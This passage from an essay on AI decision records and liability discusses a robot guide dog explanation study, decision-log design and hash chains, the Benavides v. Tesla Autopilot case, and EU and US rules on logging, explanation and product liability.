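Young, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, tested spoken explanations on a four-legged robot guide dog. Twelve people each held its harness and walked along a corridor with chairs and passers-by. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the rest wore eye masks. The robot's planner chose the path, and the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 described the planned path and detected obstacles in phrases of up to eight words. The explanations depended on an internet connection because the model runs on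 Anthropic's servers.

One version of the robot mentioned only obstacles, and the other two also described its route. People rated highest the version that described the route and called the language model every three seconds. A version that used more camera images and called the model every two seconds scored lower. Its trust rating was 3.49 out of 5, compared with 3.81, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Sighted people found the frequent messages tiring, but the two blind participants did not.

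Trust was almost perfectly correlated with satisfaction with the explanations, at 0.949. That does not show that good explanations caused the trust, because people filled in both questionnaires together, and both sets of answers may simply reflect whether they liked the robot. Every version of the robot spoke, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations were better than silence.

Both blind participants said that the robot's definite way of speaking made them trust it, and one said that "it wasn't guessing." But both versions that described the route sometimes announced a turn that was not there, and some participants had minor collisions with walls or beams that the robot's detector did not recognise. A robot that said "possibly a turn ahead" when its position was uncertain might have been more trustworthy but received lower ratings.

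The study's most useful observation is that participants said they trusted the robot more after it carried out a movement it had announced. Even someone who cannot see the obstacle can check an advance announcement by feeling whether the robot turns. At least one participant noticed a mismatch between an announcement and a movement, and was less satisfied with the explanations as a result. This check shows whether the robot moves as announced, but not whether the turn was a good idea.

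## Records and legal responsibility for local decisions

A decision record is the data a device keeps so that somebody can reconstruct a decision afterwards. When a local decision injures someone, investigators usually arrive weeks or years later and have to work with whatever the device stored. A reason that the device showed briefly on a screen but did not save does not help them, however good it was.

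### What a device has to store

An investigator needs to know when the decision happened, what input the model received, which version of the model ran, what it put out and with what confidence, what the device then did, and what any person did about it. Most of this takes little space. For a model with eight classes, a record could have this layout:

| Contents | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Time | 8 |
| Device number and running count of records | 16 |
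| Fingerprint of the model file | 32 |
| Fingerprint of the settings, such as thresholds | 32 |
| Fingerprint of the input | 32 |
| Fingerprint of the previous record | 32 |
| Scores for the eight classes | 32 |
| The device's action | 4 |
| Later human action and its time | 12 |
| Total | 200 |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short number computed from a file. Any change to the file gives a different number, so the fingerprint identifies a model or a picture without containing it.

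A device that saves one such 200-byte record every second produces about 17 megabytes a day. A raw colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes 150,528 bytes, so saving one every second produces about 13 gigabytes a day. A 32-gigabyte memory card would hold five years of records but only two and a half days of pictures. A microcontroller with one megabyte of free storage would run out in 83 minutes even if it saved only records, so it has to record less often or send its records to a larger computer.

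Designers therefore keep only the pictures taken around chosen events. The device holds the last few seconds of pictures in a buffer that it constantly overwrites, and saves the buffer when it rejects a part or brakes hard, or when a person overrides it. At one picture a second, the pictures from ten seconds before an event to ten seconds after it take up about 3 megabytes.

The weakness of this scheme is that what gets saved usually depends on the device's own output. A camera that stores pictures only of rejected parts has none of the defective parts it passed, which are the ones customers complain about. The plastics factory could also save pictures of a random 1% of accepted parts. At 16 parts every 20 seconds, that adds about 670 pictures a day, or about 51 megabytes in colour at the camera's resolution. The factory would still have no picture of most missed defects, but it could estimate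 how often the camera misses them.

Device clocks can also be inaccurate. A cheap quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by 1.7 seconds a day, so a device that has been offline for a month may be almost a minute off. The running count still preserves the order of events.

Repeating a decision exactly requires more data than the picture taken at that moment. Software that tracks moving objects also depends on earlier pictures, and a driving model such as Alpamayo starts each path from random numbers, which the car would have to store too.

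### Tampering, privacy and access

The fingerprint of the previous record links all the records into a chain:

hₙ = H(contents of record n, hₙ₋₁)

Here H is the fingerprint function and hₙ is the fingerprint of record n. If someone edits an old record, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy stored in the next record. A maker with full control of the device could recompute the whole chain, so the device should regularly send its latest fingerprint, which is only 32 bytes, to a third party with no stake in a dispute. The chain protects a record from later changes but does not ensure that it was correct when written. If faulty software records a score of 0.93 where the model computed 0.39, the chain preserves the wrong number.

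Records also expose people. Even without pictures, a door sensor's log reveals when a family is out. Storing only the fingerprint of each picture prevents the most serious exposure, but a fingerprint can only confirm that a copy somebody else kept is authentic. A household camera could instead encrypt its pictures, give the key to the owner and delete them after a month unless someone reports an incident. This works when the owner is the injured party, but a passer-by harmed by the device would need a court order to get the pictures before they were deleted.

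A stored record is of little use to others if only the maker can find or decode it. The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets users of connected products obtain the data those products generate. Its preamble excludes information that a company derives from the data with complex proprietary algorithms, so a maker might argue that a model's scores are excluded.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

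The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes a fatal crash near Key Largo on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot ran on the car's own computer and controlled steering and speed under the driver's supervision. McGee had pressed the accelerator and was doing 62 miles an hour, above Autopilot's limit of 45 on that road. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died, and he was seriously injured.

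The car had detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no warning and did not brake. About 1.65 seconds before the impact, Autopilot aborted with a visual alert but no stated cause.

After a crash, a Tesla packs what its systems detected and planned into a compressed file, called the snapshot package, and sends it to the company. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla's servers normally unpack the file, spread its parts over a storage system and index them by the number of the car's computer and the number of the trip. Tesla can then build a video that overlays the car's detections on the camera picture. When Benavides Leon's family and Angulo asked for the crash data in May 2023, Tesla searched under both numbers, found no package and concluded that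 the car had never sent one.

*Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui) reports that Tesla did have the data. Its servers confirmed receipt within moments, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely do. Two months later, a police investigator took the car's control units to a Tesla service centre and came away with data that a technician called corrupted. The police kept the units. The plaintiffs' lawyers obtained them in 2024, and a hacker who studies Tesla's computers found the data package within minutes in a forensic copy. He had opposed powering up the original unit because doing so can start software updates that endanger the data.

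In April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that Tesla had been negligent in failing to find the package, but she saw too little evidence that it had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy data. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a Tesla software engineer testified that someone at the company had probably acted to delete the server copy. The judge made Tesla pay for the recovery but refused the plaintiffs' request to penalize the company by treating the alleged defect as proven.

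The recovered data show some of what the car detected, but not why it did not brake. One frame of the video shows the car detecting a vehicle at about 170 feet, and a later one shows a pedestrian at about 116. At 62 miles an hour, a car covers 170 feet in 1.9 seconds. Hard braking from that speed takes roughly 160 feet on a dry road, so a car that braked fully at that moment would have had barely enough room to stop. The plaintiffs maintained that the radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet, which would have left almost four seconds. But their own expert, Alan Moore, never firmly concluded that emergency braking should have triggered. At the trial, Tesla's lawyer argued that the video proved McGee had time to react, while the plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the same video proved the car had failed to warn him.

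In August 2025, the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. Tesla's share of the compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

The jury gave no reasons, so nobody can tell how much the missing data influenced these sums. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) called the data dispute irrelevant and highly prejudicial. It pointed out that the judge had ruled out the data handling as a basis for punitive damages but still let the plaintiffs argue that the handling showed a guilty conscience. It also quoted one of the plaintiffs' experts, who had told the press that the jury tied the punitive damages to a cover-up. Even if this was unfair,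 as Tesla argues, the company would not have faced that argument if it had found the file in 2023.

In February 2026, Judge Bloom rejected the motion and wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that supports Tesla's side, filed a brief in July 2026 arguing that product liability law should not require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending after that filing.

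### Logging and explanation in European law

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to keep decision records, but its coverage of local devices is limited because its main duties concern high-risk systems. These are systems used for certain purposes, such as biometric identification, hiring and credit scoring, or as safety components in some regulated products. A camera that sorts plastic parts is not normally high-risk. The Act also largely excludes cars, which Article 2 leaves to vehicle approval law.

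Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. For most of these systems, it specifies what the logs are for, such as tracing risks and monitoring operation, but not what they must contain. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, the log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. Makers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. At one 200-byte record a second, six months of logs would take up about 3 gigabytes.

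Articles 13 and 14 require the maker to supply instructions that allow users to interpret the output, and to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, avoid over-relying on it, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

None of these duties applies yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that amendments in effect since 27 July 2026 replaced the original start date of 2 August 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, on 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. Most high-risk edge devices that control a machine will fall under the later date. The transparency duties in Article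 50 have applied since August 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They include telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, which does not explain a decision.

Article 86 gives people significantly affected by a decision the right to have the organisation that made it explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only the listed high-risk uses, except critical infrastructure, so a pedestrian hit by a car cannot invoke it. The right is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, and courts may have to settle whether it already applies.

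Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people an older right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision about them is fully automated and has legal or similarly serious effects. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract of about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far a change in her data would have altered the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If a company claims that the information includes trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's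 interests against the person's.

The ruling concerned a credit score produced on a server, but it would also apply to a door camera that uses face recognition to refuse someone entry to their workplace. For edge devices, the most important words in the ruling are "actually applied". An explanation from a full-precision model on the maker's server may not meet that standard, because the compressed copy on the device can base its decisions on different factors.

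### Liability and recorders

The new Product Liability Directive gives makers a stronger motive to keep evidence. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product and does not require the injured person to prove negligence. Under Article 9, a claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and the court can require the maker to present it in an understandable form. If the maker fails to disclose it, the court must presume under Article 10 that the product was defective, though the maker can rebut that presumption.

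In *Benavides*, Judge Bloom refused to treat the defect as established largely because the plaintiffs had not proved bad faith. The Directive's presumption depends instead on the failure to disclose, so honest confusion over an index might be enough to trigger it. Tesla's 33% share implies total compensation of about $129 million. Under the Directive, the maker of a defective car would owe the victims all of the damages even if a third party, such as an inattentive driver, shared the blame. The maker would then have to recover the driver's share from the driver.

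The duty covers only evidence that the maker has. Two other presumptions limit the advantage this gives a maker who records nothing. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or its causal role is likely. A court must also presume a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, and the preamble mentions products that lack legally required logging.

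The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires machines to record interventions in their safety software and keep the log, along with the versions installed, for five years. If a safety function has self-evolving behaviour, the machine must also record data on its safety-related decisions and keep them for one year. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that the 2026 amendments to the AI Act also changed this regulation. The logs are kept solely to demonstrate compliance to national authorities that make a reasoned request. A worker injured by a robot arm therefore has no direct right to read them and has to go through a court.

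United Nations rules, which the EU and many countries outside it apply, cover two kinds of recorder in cars. The event data recorder in Regulation No. 160 stores speed, braking and similar values for about five seconds before a crash. It shows what the car did but not what its software detected. Regulation No. 157, on systems that drive by themselves in their lane, adds a recorder that tracks whether the driver or the system was in control. It logs each activation, handover request, emergency manoeuvre and detected collision, with the time, the reason where there is one and a way to identify the software version. The rule covers cars that take over the task of watching the road, which McGee's did not. Had it applied, a handover request would have come with a reason code, but his car provided none for its abort. The time stamps need only be accurate to within a second, during which a car at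 62 miles an hour travels 91 feet. Neither recorder has to keep camera pictures.

### The position in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. Federal rules do not require carmakers to install an event data recorder, but they specify what an installed recorder must store. A change adopted in December 2024 extends the recording before a crash from 5 seconds to 20 and raises the sampling rate from 2 samples a second to 10. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the recorder's data belong to the car's owner or lessee, and others generally need consent or a court order to read them. The act concerns the standard recorder, so it does not settle who may read a file like Tesla's snapshot package. The federal safety regulator also requires carmakers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving.

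People seeking records or redress must rely mostly on state liability law and on discovery, the stage before a trial in which each side must hand over evidence. Discovery can produce much more evidence than a European right to an explanation. In *Benavides*, it produced internal testimony, warning logs and raw detections, but it took more than a year and a forensic expert, and it would have failed if the police had scrapped the control units. Few people would do all this over a faulty heating controller. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not extract the data from a crash today.

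### What each kind of evidence can prove

A company is accountable for a decision only if somebody outside the company can test its account of the decision and impose consequences if the account fails the test. An explanation that the company generates and nobody can check therefore doesn't make it accountable, although advocates of explainability often argue that explanations do.

Suppose the factory's camera passes a clip with a missing pin, and the clip later fails and hurts someone. The investigator might have a saved heat map, a decision record, or the original picture together with the exact model:

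| Question | Heat map | Decision record | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model version ran? | No | Yes | Can confirm it |
| What did the device do, and when? | No | Yes | No |
| Which part of the picture counted? | Perhaps | No | Yes, by editing the picture |
| Would a different threshold have caught the fault? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would an older model or a better lamp have caught it? | No | No | Yes for the model, roughly for the lamp |
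| Did anyone have time to step in? | No | Yes, if it includes alerts | No |

A heat map is the weakest of the three because someone still has to interpret the pattern it shows, and its value depends on how faithfully it reflects the network's computation. The decision record can damage a maker without explaining anything. If it shows a defect score of 0.46 against a threshold of 0.50, and the factory had raised the threshold from 0.40 the week before to reduce waste, the important decision was a manager's choice to raise the threshold, which no attribution computed from the network would have revealed.

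Replaying a decision can test what caused it. The investigator first runs the stored picture through the model and checks that the score matches the record. A mismatch can reveal a false record or the wrong model. The investigator can then add a pin to the picture, remove a shadow or load last month's model, and see whether the result changes. This requires the original picture, the model file, the same software and preferably the same chip. A maker who stores every released model in a sealed archive can supply most of these at little cost, but seldom has the picture.

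A perfect replay would not be enough to decide a case like *Benavides*. It could show that the planner gave the Tahoe too little weight, but the jury also had to consider what a buyer could reasonably expect and whether Tesla should have let Autopilot run on that road. Tesla's manual limited the steering function to highways and other limited-access roads, but the car allowed it on a two-lane country road. People at Tesla chose to allow this years before the crash, and the evidence of that choice came from documents and testimony.

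Explanations are still useful before a dispute reaches court, and most disputes never get that far. The Austrian customer noticed a wrong entry in her data without a forensic expert. A counterfactual such as "the door would have opened if your registered photograph were less than five years old" gives a person something to correct or contest. It supports accountability as long as the device also keeps a record that a regulator can check it against.

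### Who takes the blame

Records can also direct blame at the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared human operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. She argued that when a partly automated system fails, responsibility tends to fall on the nearest person, who may have had little control over it, and that this protects the system and its makers.

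McGee fits the description only in part. He had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at his speed, and he testified that nothing prevented him from avoiding the crash. The alert came too late to save anyone. It sounded 1.65 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 150 feet away, roughly the distance it needed to stop even if he had reacted instantly. He is to blame because he had a duty to watch the road throughout, and a rule that excused him would have given other drivers less reason to do so.

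The same logs are also evidence against Tesla. In three months of ownership, McGee had collected 23 "strikeouts", penalties for inattentive driving, including one on the fatal trip. The car recorded his inattention, but its design let him pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and continue with Autopilot on, which he often did. Splitting responsibility between McGee and Tesla seems more defensible than either side's preferred answer, though the exact percentages are a matter of judgement.

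The worry is more serious for people who could not have done better. An operator who oversees one container every 0.6 seconds is nominally responsible for 48,000 in an eight-hour shift. If the log lists that operator as the reviewer of each one, the entries show only who was on duty. Experiments on human oversight give little reason to expect the operator to catch the errors even at a slower pace. A plant manager could still cite the log after an accident and attribute the fault to human error.

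A fairer record would include what the screen displayed and when, how long the person had before the action took effect, and whether the controls allowed them to stop it. These entries take a few dozen bytes. They also let an employer monitor staff closely, so workers need limits on how the entries are used, such as access only after an incident. Where the log shows that the person had less time than anyone would need, responsibility should pass to whoever designed the process and called it supervised. The AI Act supports this conclusion for the systems it covers, because it requires overseers to have competence and authority. For most local devices, a court would have to reach the same conclusion through ordinary negligence or product law.
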